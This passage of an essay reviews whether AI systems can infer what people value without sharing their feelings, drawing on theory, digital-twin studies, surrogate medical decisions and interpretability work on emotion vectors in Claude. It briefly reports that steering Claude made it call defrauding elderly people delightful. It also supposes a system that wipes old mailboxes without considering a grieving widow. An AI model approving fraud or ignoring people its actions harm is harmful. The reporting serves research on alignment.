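People do make such decisions every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong later suggested that these assumptions come from an evolved "empathy module". Write E_H for the module of a person H, h_K for the record of another person K's behaviour, and ȟ_K for K's own inner record, including thoughts that nobody else can observe. Then, for a third person J, Armstrong's claim is that

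E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(ȟ_K)

Two observers who watch K roughly agree with each other, and with K, about what K wants. People also have a second module, which uses these conclusions to predict behaviour. Because it evolved together with the module that infers wants, attributing wants to people helps us predict what they do. This makes wants seem like something we simply observe.

In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong supports the idea that people have a mental device built for reading humans by pointing to the errors it would produce. People attribute motives to the wind, the stars and the stock market, as we might expect if they were using that device on things that aren't human. He expects that humans and aliens would misjudge each other, however much information each had. Elsewhere he suggests that a superintelligent AI could predict and manipulate people perfectly and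 still conclude that they are fully rational, and he adds that this conclusion would not be wrong.

The formula is at best a rough approximation, because both strangers and long-standing couples did poorly in experiments on accuracy. Still, people almost never make the kind of mistake the theorem allows. A husband may misjudge how strongly his wife feels about a film, but he is unlikely to suspect that she hates everything she chooses. Ordinary observers seem to share a good sense of whether people want something or want to avoid it, but a much worse sense of the details.

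Agreement between observers doesn't show that the assumptions are innate, either. People grow up hearing others explain what they want, and might learn the same assumptions that way.

### Could aliens learn what "want" means?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Armstrong's post with a version of this idea. He wrote that people need no special module to learn what a doorknob is. They hear the word in ten situations, notice what those situations have in common, and attach the word to that. He thinks they could learn about motivation in the same way.

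Byrnes also imagines someone's first day in a factory. A colleague says that the big machine is "flooping" again, and hits it. After seeing this many times, the newcomer learns that flooping usually involves a certain noise, a loose belt and a gear out of place. Neither of them can settle some borderline cases, but the newcomer now knows more or less what flooping is. Aliens could similarly learn from labelled examples what it is to want to take a walk, then to want to braid one's hair, then to want to be accepted, and eventually what wanting is in general. Byrnes assumes that the aliens form concepts in a way at least vaguely like ours, which he finds plausible because they live in the same universe, but he doesn't assume that they have anything like our motives or biases.

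Armstrong disagreed, arguing that doorknobs exist in the world, even if the category has fuzzy edges, whereas goals are interpretations we put on agents. Two very different interpretations can be equally valid, even for someone who knows every physical fact.

This answer doesn't seem to refute Byrnes. If wanting is partly a matter of how humans interpret one another, aliens can learn those interpretations too, since interpreting is also something people do. The labels would also rule out the reversed explanation, because people describe a woman who keeps ringing her husband's greeting as wanting to hear it. Armstrong is right that somebody has to supply the labels, and that the aliens couldn't have got them by watching unlabelled behaviour. Byrnes said he wasn't disputing the theorem. On his account, the aliens borrow human assumptions instead of having evolved them.

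Observers without human-like minds may still go wrong in unfamiliar cases. Byrnes expects their concepts to match ours only in clear cases, and Armstrong expects judgements learned in typical situations to generalise badly to strange ones. But human observers face the same difficulty. Evolution didn't prepare anyone to judge, for example, whether a widow would want a computer program that imitated her husband's voice.

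### Does the module have to feel anything?

Armstrong calls his module "empathy", but nothing in his argument requires it to produce feelings. To satisfy his formula, it only has to turn a record of behaviour into a judgement about what someone wants, and to agree with other people's judgements. Langley, Cirstea and colleagues (2022), in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, suggest that theory-based inference resembles "cold", unemotional thinking and that simulation is "hotter", because it relies on one's own motivations, but they think each involves both kinds of thinking.

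Byrnes thinks people simulate one another, and have social feelings about someone only when they do. He also thinks they can stop, so that a prison guard who no longer sees prisoners as people doesn't mind their suffering but can still recognise that one is trying to escape. Armstrong answered that dehumanising people also causes errors of judgement, such as seeing a hostile group as united and deliberately evil when its members disagree. Neither cites an experiment, and such errors might come from the hostility rather than from the missing feeling.

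Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, commented on Berg's *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory* (2021) that he expects a system that learns to predict humans well to learn what they think and feel "for free", because it needs that knowledge to make good predictions. Affective empathy, he writes, is "not something that's inherently necessary for predictive accuracy". In the same discussion, Byrnes reports that a couple of autistic people, whom he found excellent at understanding others, told him that learning to do so felt like learning how car engines work.

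These are opinions and an anecdote, though they agree with the evidence from people who have never felt pain. Hubinger's claim is about prediction, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that perfect prediction isn't enough to reveal values. The gap between predicting people and knowing their values may be narrower than that suggests. A system that could predict everything people do could predict what the widow would say if asked why she keeps the line. To infer her values from that answer, it would need to assume that people's sincere answers are usually about right. It couldn't learn that assumption from observation alone, but a programmer could supply it without giving the system any feelings.

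### Assumptions about people in general

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed Bayesian theory of mind, which builds in assumptions as probabilities. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) explains the approach with the example of a man called Ben who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label.

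Suppose an observer thinks that people who want anchovies pick this can 90% of the time, and that people who want tuna pick it by mistake 5% of the time. If Ben is a stranger, and the observer considers both wants equally likely beforehand, the probability that he wants anchovies is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%. But if the observer knows that Ben hates anchovies, and so starts with only a 2% chance that he wants them, the probability is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or about 27%, which means he probably picked the can by mistake.

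The 90% and 5% are assumptions about Ben's planner, and the starting probabilities are assumptions about his wants. An observer can make both kinds of assumption without ever having tasted fish. But good starting probabilities have to come from outside the method. An observer who began by assuming that people usually want the opposite of what they choose could do the calculation correctly and still be wrong about what people want.

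De Font-Reaulx wants to extend the method to things people have never had a chance to choose. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as staying healthy. He proposes that an outcome's value to a person is its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to the chances of other outcomes the person values.

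Suppose Miriam is deciding whether to have a flu vaccine. Catching flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss from flu falls from 10 to 4, so the vaccine is worth 6 to her as a means of avoiding flu. If she dislikes needles enough to count the injection itself as −2, the vaccine's total value is 4. If she believed she was already immune, the vaccine would not change her risk and its total value would be −2. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning program, given only the fact that she had the injection, might infer that she likes being vaccinated.

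This recovers some of the reasons that a ranking of options leaves out. An observer who knew that the widow keeps the line for the greeting could predict that a plan to wipe every old mailbox would devastate her, even if no such plan had ever come up. But the observer has to know some of a person's values already, because the same behaviour can have different reasons. Miriam may have had the vaccine because her employer insisted, and the widow may value dialling her husband's number for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx's framework shows how a system without feelings could start from a few known values and infer many others by reasoning about causes. No experiment yet shows how accurate it would be.

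### Using the system's own mind

A system could also treat others as versions of itself, as simulation theorists think people do. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) built agents that partly work this way. (Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that describes perception and action as ways of reducing expected surprise.) Each agent represents its partner with a model of the same form as its model of itself, and learns the partner's particular traits, such as how readily it returns a favour, from its behaviour.

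The agents play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. A number called λ determines how much weight an agent gives to its partner's points as opposed to its own. Suppose an agent thinks its partner is 80% likely to cooperate. Cooperating would earn the agent 2.4 points on average and its partner 3.4, while defecting would earn the agent 4.2 and its partner 0.2. With λ at 0, only the agent's own points count, so it does better by defecting. With λ at 0.5, cooperating scores 2.9 and defecting 2.2, so the agent does better by cooperating, even though its prediction about its partner is the same.

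In the simulations, better prediction with λ at 0 did not produce cooperation, which illustrates that understanding a partner differs from caring about it. But the experiment hardly tests whether simulating others helps anyone discover their values, because Albarracin and colleagues tell each agent what every outcome is worth to its partner. A separate module predicts the partner's next move, and the matched models supply only a shared description of the game. Albarracin and colleagues also say they don't model the sharing of feelings.

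Bennett and Maruyama (2021), in *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to claiming that a system needs something like human feelings. They propose, but have not built, a robot with goals that approximate pleasure, pain and hunger. It would learn "mirror symbols", each standing for both something the robot does or undergoes and the same thing in somebody else. When it saw a person suffer, it would recall its own suffering, which it wanted to end, and infer that the person wants theirs to end too. Bennett and Maruyama hold that agents need "similar compulsions" and comparable past experiences to infer one another's intentions correctly.

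Bennett and Maruyama's apparent claim that unfeeling observers must fail in principle depends on their definition of inferring intent as interpreting someone's behaviour in terms of one's own goals. On that definition, an observer with very different goals will get the answer wrong. The definition leaves out theory-based inference.

Bennett and Maruyama also concede that a robot without humanlike goals could watch how people react, connect their visible pain or pleasure with its symbols, and so infer something of what they are going through. They suggest using what the robot learns to make its own goals more humanlike. But the robot would have to understand people fairly well to do this, so at least some understanding could come before anything like shared feeling. They don't claim that the robot would be conscious, so even their stronger requirement is for functional emotion, not felt experience.

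### Learning from labelled behaviour

Engineers have tested a version of Byrnes's proposal. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues train a program on examples of behaviour whose reward function they already know. They don't tell it how rational the behaviour is or what form the mistakes take. One part of the program turns the behaviour into a summary of the task, and another uses that summary to predict how good any situation would be. If the training examples came from people who reliably did the opposite of what they wanted, the program could learn to infer what they wanted by reversing their choices.

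Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions and with enough examples, this method makes the best possible use of the evidence in the behaviour. It scored close to the maximum on an existing test of inferring rewards from flawed behaviour. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, it also worked from very poor demonstrations, to the extent that they contained information about the goal. The program has no humanlike motives, and the researchers gave it no built-in knowledge of how agents pursue rewards.

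The guarantee holds only if the new behaviour is of the same kind as in training. A program trained on the behaviour of calm shoppers might badly misread the widow on a Sunday. The experiments also leave out the hardest part of the problem. Researchers choose the reward in a simulated task, but they can't look up a grieving woman's true reward function and attach it to a recording of her behaviour.

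The nearest substitute is what people say. When the widow says "I keep it for his voice", she labels her own behaviour, and novels, letters and advice columns contain many more such labels. A language model learns from this kind of text, and researchers can measure how well it then infers what people want. People misreport their values, as Rafael did when he called football worthless, and choosing which labels to trust also takes judgement. In Armstrong's example, a programmer training a clickbait detector has to pick out articles that people would click on but wouldn't really want to read, and each choice puts some of the programmer's own assumptions about people into the system.

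## How well do language models and other predictors infer what people value?

If Byrnes is right that aliens could learn what wanting is from labelled examples, language models should make fairly accurate judgments about people in ordinary situations and less accurate ones in strange situations. Most tests so far cover only what a typical person would feel. Fewer cover what a particular person would choose, and hardly any cover what that person values.

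### What would most people feel?

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six language models five tests. Some questions are about what a character feels. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Others are about how best to calm somebody down or settle a quarrel at work. The models got 81% right on average, compared with 56% for the people, many of them students, in the studies that introduced the tests. The weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 76%.

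The models may have been trained on some of these questions, because the full question lists for three of the tests are public. But the models did best (86%) on a fourth test, whose questions are under copyright. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions for all five tests. Few of these closely resembled the originals, and 467 people found them about as hard as the originals. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain much of the models' lead.

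A bigger limitation is that Alfonso is fictional, so nobody could ask him how he felt. The test's correct answer comes instead from a psychological theory about which situations produce which emotions. An observer with good general knowledge should do well on such a test, just as Cronbach's guesser could do well at judging a Harvard graduate.

*Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) tested 11 models. GPT-4o scored 80% on the test that includes Alfonso, compared with 71% for psychology students in Sydney. Three models also got perfect marks on stories about white lies and double bluffs. This second result is less impressive because the human comparison groups were children, and the highest-scoring group was British eight-year-olds.

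The models differed much more in how well they read emotions from pictures. GPT-4o averaged 83% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while students in Milan averaged 67%. The gap between the two models is more likely due to how their companies trained them on images than to any difference in what they feel.

Newer models still make mistakes about social situations. *ZenGen* (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 3,481 questions about beliefs, emotions, negotiations and social norms, and the best model got 72% right. But about half of the questions were rewritten versions that the researchers kept partly because models got them wrong. The 72% score is therefore useful for finding weaknesses but of little use for comparing the models with people.

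### Asking a model whether it shares feelings

Williams and Rosman also gave the models the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, on which people report how readily they respond to others' feelings. Psychology students averaged about 44.5 points. GPT-4o scored 14, and Copilot and several smaller models scored 0. Williams and Rosman conclude that language models have high cognitive empathy and low affective empathy.

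The test scores support the first half of that conclusion, but the questionnaire can't support the second. A student can answer it by recalling times when a friend was upset, and although memory and vanity distort the answer, it has some connection with what the student felt. A model's answer depends on how its makers trained it to talk about itself and on any text it receives before the conversation. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how companion apps supply a character's name, age and history in an editable file, while the underlying model stays the same. A file describing a tender-hearted nurse would probably raise GPT-4o's questionnaire score a good deal without changing the network.

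A model might have learned to claim or deny functional emotions regardless of whether it has them, so testing whether it has anything like shared feeling means examining its internal states.

### One person's choices

A digital twin is a language model given a real person's answers to many questions so that it can predict their answers to others. In the best-known study, from 2024, Joon Sung Park's team built twins from long interviews. People don't always answer the same question the same way, so the team divided each twin's accuracy by the share of answers the person repeated two weeks later. For example, if a twin correctly predicts 68% of a person's answers and the person repeats 80% of them, the twin's score is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85.

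*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that Park's twins scored 0.83 on a general survey of American attitudes when given interviews alone, and 0.86 when also given survey answers. Twins given only facts such as age and sex scored 0.74. The interview-based twins scored lower (0.66) on economic games, in which people decide what to do with money.

A larger set of digital twins uses more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that these twins are 71.7% accurate, about 88% of the accuracy people reach when they answer the same questions again.

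Much of the accuracy in these figures comes from knowing how people in general answer. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested twins on new questions and scored how close each prediction came to the real answer. Twins with full personal histories scored 0.748, twins with only demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. If people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, always guessing the exact middle would score 0.75 on this kind of measure.

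The personal histories did help a little with predicting which people would give higher answers than others. They may have helped Park's twins more because an interview reveals more about a person than a questionnaire does, or because the new questions were less closely related to the information the twins were given.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same weakness in predictions of personality. A model can have a small average error by guessing that everyone is fairly typical, and in many of the tests the models' predictions were close to this. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. A model that predicts this way would do badly on unusual people, even if it did well on most others.

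Models can still learn something about people beyond their political allegiance. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested six older models on Brazilians' choices between policy proposals. The models usually predicted these choices better than a simple rule that left-wing voters prefer any proposal by Lula to any by Bolsonaro. When both proposals came from the same candidate, so that the rule couldn't help, the models were right 65% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

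Language models don't always make good use of information about a person's past decisions. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers showed language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, then asked them to predict that person's other decisions. The examples hardly improved the models' predictions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions got 82% right, so the examples did contain information about the person's moral preferences that ordinary statistics could extract.

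### One person's values

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model can infer values from ordinary talk. Twenty people chatted with an AI companion for a month, exchanging an average of about 160 messages each. A language model then used the conversations to fill in a 57-item questionnaire on each person's behalf, and the participants also filled it in themselves. The questionnaire measures 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and care for nature, on a scale from 1 to 6.

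The model's ratings matched the person's own ratings 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Random ratings would match about 17% of the time and come within one point a third to half of the time. The model clearly did better than chance, but guessing what people usually value would too.

The model's mistakes are more informative than the total. It rated one man's concern for national security at 2, when he had put 5, because the subject had never come up in the chat. After reading the model's explanation, he began to wonder whether it was right. Another man rated his love of nature at 6 and expected his comments about meditation to reveal it, but the model gave it a 2. In both cases, the model rated a value low because the man hadn't mentioned it. A person who had only read the chats might easily have made the same mistake.

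Participants also compared the two sets of ratings without knowing which was which, and a quarter of them thought the model's represented them better. Some had misread the questionnaire, and one Korean participant said that Koreans tend to pick the middle of any scale. As with Rafael, who says football is worthless, a person's statements can disagree with their conversation, so a mismatch between the two sets of ratings may be the model's error or the person's.

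### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

When a patient is in a coma, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. The relative often loves the patient, has known them for decades and is distressed for them. If feeling for someone makes people much better at knowing what that person wants, it should help the relative answer correctly.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) starts from a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other representatives. Patients who could still speak for themselves said which treatments they would want in imagined emergencies, and their representatives predicted these answers correctly about 68% of the time. Representatives chosen by the patients were no more accurate than those the law would appoint, and several studies found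 that doctors were less accurate.

Shalowitz and colleagues compared relatives with a rule that ignores who the patient is. Surveys suggested that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't. The rule simply predicts that every patient agrees. On the scenarios where they could apply it, it was right 78.5% of the time, and relatives were right 78.4% of the time. (Both figures exceed 68% probably because these scenarios were easier.)

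Relatives can predict a patient's choices well and still know little about how that patient differs from others. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* studied 200 pairs of patients and representatives using stroke scenarios, and the representatives predicted the patients' choices correctly 76.5% of the time. In one scenario, 96% of them correctly predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing that the patient would want it would have scored 97.5%. In another scenario, always guessing that the patient would refuse a procedure would have scored 90.5%, compared with the representatives' 87%. Across the four scenarios, agreement was at best slightly better than chance once the researchers allowed for how common each answer was.

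Evidence is mixed on whether talking about treatment wishes helps relatives predict them. Shalowitz and colleagues found that such discussions had not made relatives more accurate, and *I Wish I Knew*, on older couples, describes similar findings. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a study in which earlier discussion was associated with much higher accuracy, and another in which relatives were more accurate after hearing the patient talk about their values with a researcher. The subject of the conversation may matter. When Eyal's team had people question their partners, the questioners became more accurate only on the statements they had asked about. A family that has talked about dignity in general may never have mentioned ventilators.

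Relatives' own feelings can also distort their judgment of what a patient wants. In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues list stress and the projection of personal biases among the reasons that people deciding for a patient often fail to honour the patient's wishes. A daughter who can't bear to lose her father may find it hard to believe that he would refuse treatment.

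In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical predictor based on surveys of what people want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that it would use characteristics such as age, religion and education. The first such predictor to use machine learning appeared in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). Using data from 1,811 Swiss adults, it predicted whether they would want resuscitation if their hearts stopped, with up to 70.6% accuracy. All three versions of the model, including one that used only demographic data, were more accurate than the participants' partners.

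Nobody thinks this program feels anything, yet it outperformed the patients' partners, who lived with them and presumably cared about them. This is evidence against the idea that accuracy requires shared feeling. However, the stroke study suggests that the program's success may be less impressive than it seems, because always guessing the more common answer might also have outperformed the partners.

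Critics objected that a patient deserves a prediction based on their own reasons, not on their age and religion. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a predictor that would try to meet this objection by further training a language model on material by or about the patient, in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They hadn't finished testing a full prototype. NUS Medicine's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early version that learns from their responses to structured scenarios.

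Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients built from real cancer patients' choices (*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*). Each choice was between two treatments that differed in features such as survival, side effects and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 more with 70.5% accuracy. Given only five, its accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a later abstract by the same team, says the earlier work on average choices used homogeneous data, so it was unclear whether such models could predict the choices of patients whose preferences differ.

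| Who or what predicted | Decisions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives and other representatives, 16 studies | Mostly life-saving treatment | 68% |
| The same, easier scenarios only | Life-saving treatment | 78.4% |
| One rule for everybody, same scenarios | Life-saving treatment | 78.5% |
| Statistical model, Swiss adults | Resuscitation | Up to 70.6% |
| GPT-4, 50 synthetic patients | Cancer treatment | 70.5% |
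| Early version from NUS Medicine | Medical trade-offs | 86.7% |

Only the second and third rows are directly comparable. As the stroke study shows, a predictor's score depends heavily on how often patients agree with one another, and that rate varies across the table.

Some critics doubt that a language model could grasp the personal reasoning behind a patient's wishes, even if it predicted them. Earp and colleagues answer that this depends on what "understand" means. A model may lack the experience of seeing how somebody's reasons fit together and still represent the reasoning correctly. This resembles the reply to Stueber, who held that understanding someone's reasons requires re-enacting them. (Two of the critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, later helped build the Swiss predictor.)

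*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* raises a more practical doubt. If a patient wrote clearly about ventilators, somebody could just read what they wrote. If they wrote only about football, it isn't obvious what a model could learn from it about their wishes on ventilators. Personalised training might help between these extremes, when the evidence is scattered through years of letters. But the model could also take the most common view in its training data and express it in the patient's favourite phrases. Digital twins often fall back on typical answers, so relatives would have reason to worry about this, particularly because the imitation might convince them.

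No method could predict patients' preferences correctly every time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences in unpredictable ways, so even a perfect record of what someone said last year can differ from what they would want now. When a patient never recovers, nobody can check the prediction.

### Missing feelings or missing data?

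The models' mistakes might show what an unfeeling observer can't learn, or merely what these models haven't learned yet. Given a choice between $45 for certain and a 50% chance of $100, many people would take the $45, even though the gamble is worth $50 on average. In 2024 Ryan Liu, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues compared the predictions of leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large record of people's real choices between gambles. The models overestimated how often people chose the option with the higher average payoff.

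Liu's team also found that people tend to assume others are rational when interpreting their choices, and that the models' interpretations closely matched people's. The students who failed to foresee what Langer's ticket holders would charge made a similar mistake even though they had feelings, so the models' mistake may not come from never having dreaded a loss. The models seem to have learned more about how people explain one another's choices, which is what most writing about choices contains, than about how people actually choose.

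If so, training on real behaviour should help. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* cites evidence that it does: Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, predicts new participants and new experiments better. It is less clear whether ordinary models still overestimate people's rationality. The twins built from 500 answers reproduce only about half of the behavioural effects tested, and Park's twins did worst on economic games. We would expect both results if the bias has lasted, but they could have other causes.

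Training data also explain cultural mistakes fairly well. Fabes and colleagues note that training text over-represents English, which biases models towards Western cultures and Western ideas about other cultures. In Yun and colleagues' study, the model overestimated how much people valued making their own choices and underestimated how much they valued tradition. That could be a Western bias, but people may also mention tradition less when they chat.

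*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a pilot study, found that medical language models differ in their default values and in how much they respond when a patient states a preference. There is no sign that the models differ in what they feel, so the cause is more likely to be how companies trained them. Giving a model feelings would not obviously help it infer what people from other cultures value, since people with strong feelings and a narrow upbringing tend to assume that everyone wants what people at home want.

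Failures to notice that something matters are the hardest mistakes to explain. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, distinguish two ways a system can respect human values. A weakly aligned system behaves acceptably because of its training or instructions, and need not understand the value at stake. For example, it might protect privacy by never disclosing anything on a list of personal details. Strong alignment requires understanding what human values are, reasoning about what people intend, and representing what their actions will cause. A strongly aligned system could recognise a threat to someone's dignity in a situation that no list covers.

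A study tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot between September 2023 and February 2024. Three questions named dignity, such as whether a man who spits on the ground as he passes a beggar violates the beggar's dignity. All three systems answered these questions well. Four other scenarios involved human values without naming them. Of the 12 answers, one succeeded and two had mixed results.

A weakly aligned system could say, when asked, that deleting a dead man's voicemail greeting would hurt his widow. But if it were asked to write a program that frees up storage by wiping mailboxes nobody has used for a year, it might do so without mentioning her.

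None of the three conditions for strong alignment requires feeling, and Khamassi and colleagues say that a system need not meet them the way humans do. But the systems did well only when asked, much like the psychopathic prisoners in Drayton's experiment. A system without feelings might therefore know what matters to the widow and still fail to consider her.

Training could produce the same pattern. Chatbots learn to answer the question they are asked, and in 2024 they were much worse at reasoning about anything else. Seven scenarios on three old systems can't distinguish these explanations, but it could help to instruct the system, before every task, to list who might be affected and what each of them would hate to lose. If its list included the widow, the system already had the knowledge and, like SM, needed only a prompt.

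## Do language models contain something that works like shared feeling?

A model's sympathetic replies are weak evidence that it shares anyone's feelings, as are its answers to an empathy questionnaire. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) points out that training can make a model sound empathetic without giving it a robust internal representation of what the user feels. But researchers can read and alter the numbers a model computes far more precisely than they can measure and alter activity in a human brain.

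### How a direction can stand for an emotion

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of usually several thousand numbers, which every layer updates using the tokens that came before.

Suppose each list had only two numbers. If they average (3, 1) while the model reads sad stories and (1, 2) across stories of every kind, the difference is (2, −1). This difference is a direction, or vector, associated with sadness. To score a new text, we multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the vector and add the results. A text with the numbers (4, 1) scores 4 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 7, and one with (1, 3) scores 1 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = −1, so the first is closer to the sad stories.

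Reading off such a score is called probing. It can show that a model has information about sadness, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests whether it does by adding the vector to the model's internal numbers as it runs. If the model then writes sadder text, the vector affects its output. In patching, researchers copy internal numbers from one text's processing into another's and check whether the answer changes to match the first text. In a knockout, they set some of the numbers to zero and see which abilities get worse.

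### An emotional map of Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used probing and steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models. They chose 171 emotion words and had Claude write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every word, about 205,000 stories in all. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey a character's desperation, for example, through events and behaviour.

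The researchers then fed the stories back to the model and averaged its numbers for each emotion, starting at the fiftieth token, by which point the emotion should be clear. They subtracted the average across all the emotions from each result, as in the example above. Finally, they removed the main patterns that also appeared when the model read unemotional dialogues.

The resulting vectors form a map much like the one psychologists draw of human emotions. The vectors differ most by roughly how pleasant the emotion is (valence), and next most by how intense it is (arousal). For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on the map correlated with the human ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal.

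Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, since even simple statistics about words contain similar structure. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on a version of Google's Gemma 2 not trained to act as an assistant. The correlation for valence was 0.72, and it was already 0.48 in the fixed numbers the model assigns to each token before it processes any context. Arousal correlated at 0.67, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar map in three other open models. A system could learn such a map from the way people write about emotions, so the map alone is little evidence of anything like feeling.

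The vectors respond to more than emotional wording. In one test, the researchers gave Claude a message from a user who feels great, has just taken some Tylenol and wants help getting more. They changed only the dose. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening amount, than when it was 1,000.

The user in this message isn't terrified, and an observer who shared their feelings would be relieved that the pain had gone and might miss the danger. The vector seems to reflect the model's assessment of the situation, which here is a better guide than the user's feelings to what the user would want once they knew the facts.

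Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect Claude's own preferences. They had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converted the choices into chess-style ratings. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated "hostile" tended to have low ones (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, a 212-point gain would raise an activity's chance of being chosen over a previously equal one from 50% to about 77%.

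Part of this effect may come from confusion. When the researchers added the "blissful" vector at the strength used in the preference test and asked Claude to describe defrauding elderly people, it wrote about making someone's day brighter. A model may rate an activity highly because it no longer understands what the activity involves. At moderate strengths, though, Claude still understood that the activity was fraud and called it delightful, so the vector can also change how Claude evaluates an activity it understands.

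### Whose emotion is it?

If Claude understood people by sharing their feelings, we might expect it to represent a user's grief in the same way as the grief of the Assistant, the character it plays in conversations. To check, researchers generated conversations between a person and an AI, randomly assigning each speaker an emotion. They then computed vectors for the person's emotion and for the AI's emotion, computing each one separately for the person's turns and the AI's turns.

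The vector for the person's emotion while the person spoke was very similar to the vector for the AI's emotion while the AI spoke. So Claude has one set of vectors for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of whoever is listening. For a given emotion, the two vectors are nearly orthogonal, so we can infer almost nothing about a text's score on one from its score on the other. The same pattern appeared when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2", and they found no set of vectors specific to the Assistant.

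So when the widow tells Claude about the greeting, Claude represents her sadness with the same vector it would use if the Assistant were sad. This resembles mirroring in Goldman's sense, in which an observer uses the same mechanism for another person's emotion as for their own. But once Claude starts to reply, it represents her sadness with a different vector, and the first vector becomes available for the Assistant's emotion.

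The vectors for the other speaker's emotion also seem to include a reaction to that emotion. The researchers used these vectors to steer Claude's reply to the message "Hi, Claude". They also compared each vector with those for the present speaker's emotions to find the most similar ones.

| Other speaker's emotion | Claude's steered reply | Most similar emotions in the present speaker |
|---|---|---|
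| Afraid | Tells the other person they are safe | Valiant, paranoid, vigilant |
| Angry | Apologises | Sorry, guilty, docile |
| Nervous | Says not to worry and offers help | Impatient, grumpy, irritated |
| Loving | Talks gratefully about someone it misses | Grief-stricken, heartbroken, overwhelmed |

These similarities are modest, with none above about 0.36 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Some of the steered replies made little sense, and the two measures do not always agree. For example, Claude reassures a nervous person, although the vector for that person's nervousness is closest to impatience. "Afraid" and "trapped" also come slightly further down the list for a frightened speaker, which is some sign of contagion.

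Across all the emotions, the pleasantness of the other speaker's emotion was almost unrelated to the pleasantness of the most similar present-speaker emotions (a correlation of 0.07). Arousal was negatively correlated (−0.47), so an agitated speaker tended to be matched with a calmer response, much as a good counsellor would respond. However, Claude wrote the conversations the researchers used to compute the vectors, so the pattern may reflect norms in Claude's writing about how people ought to respond to one another.

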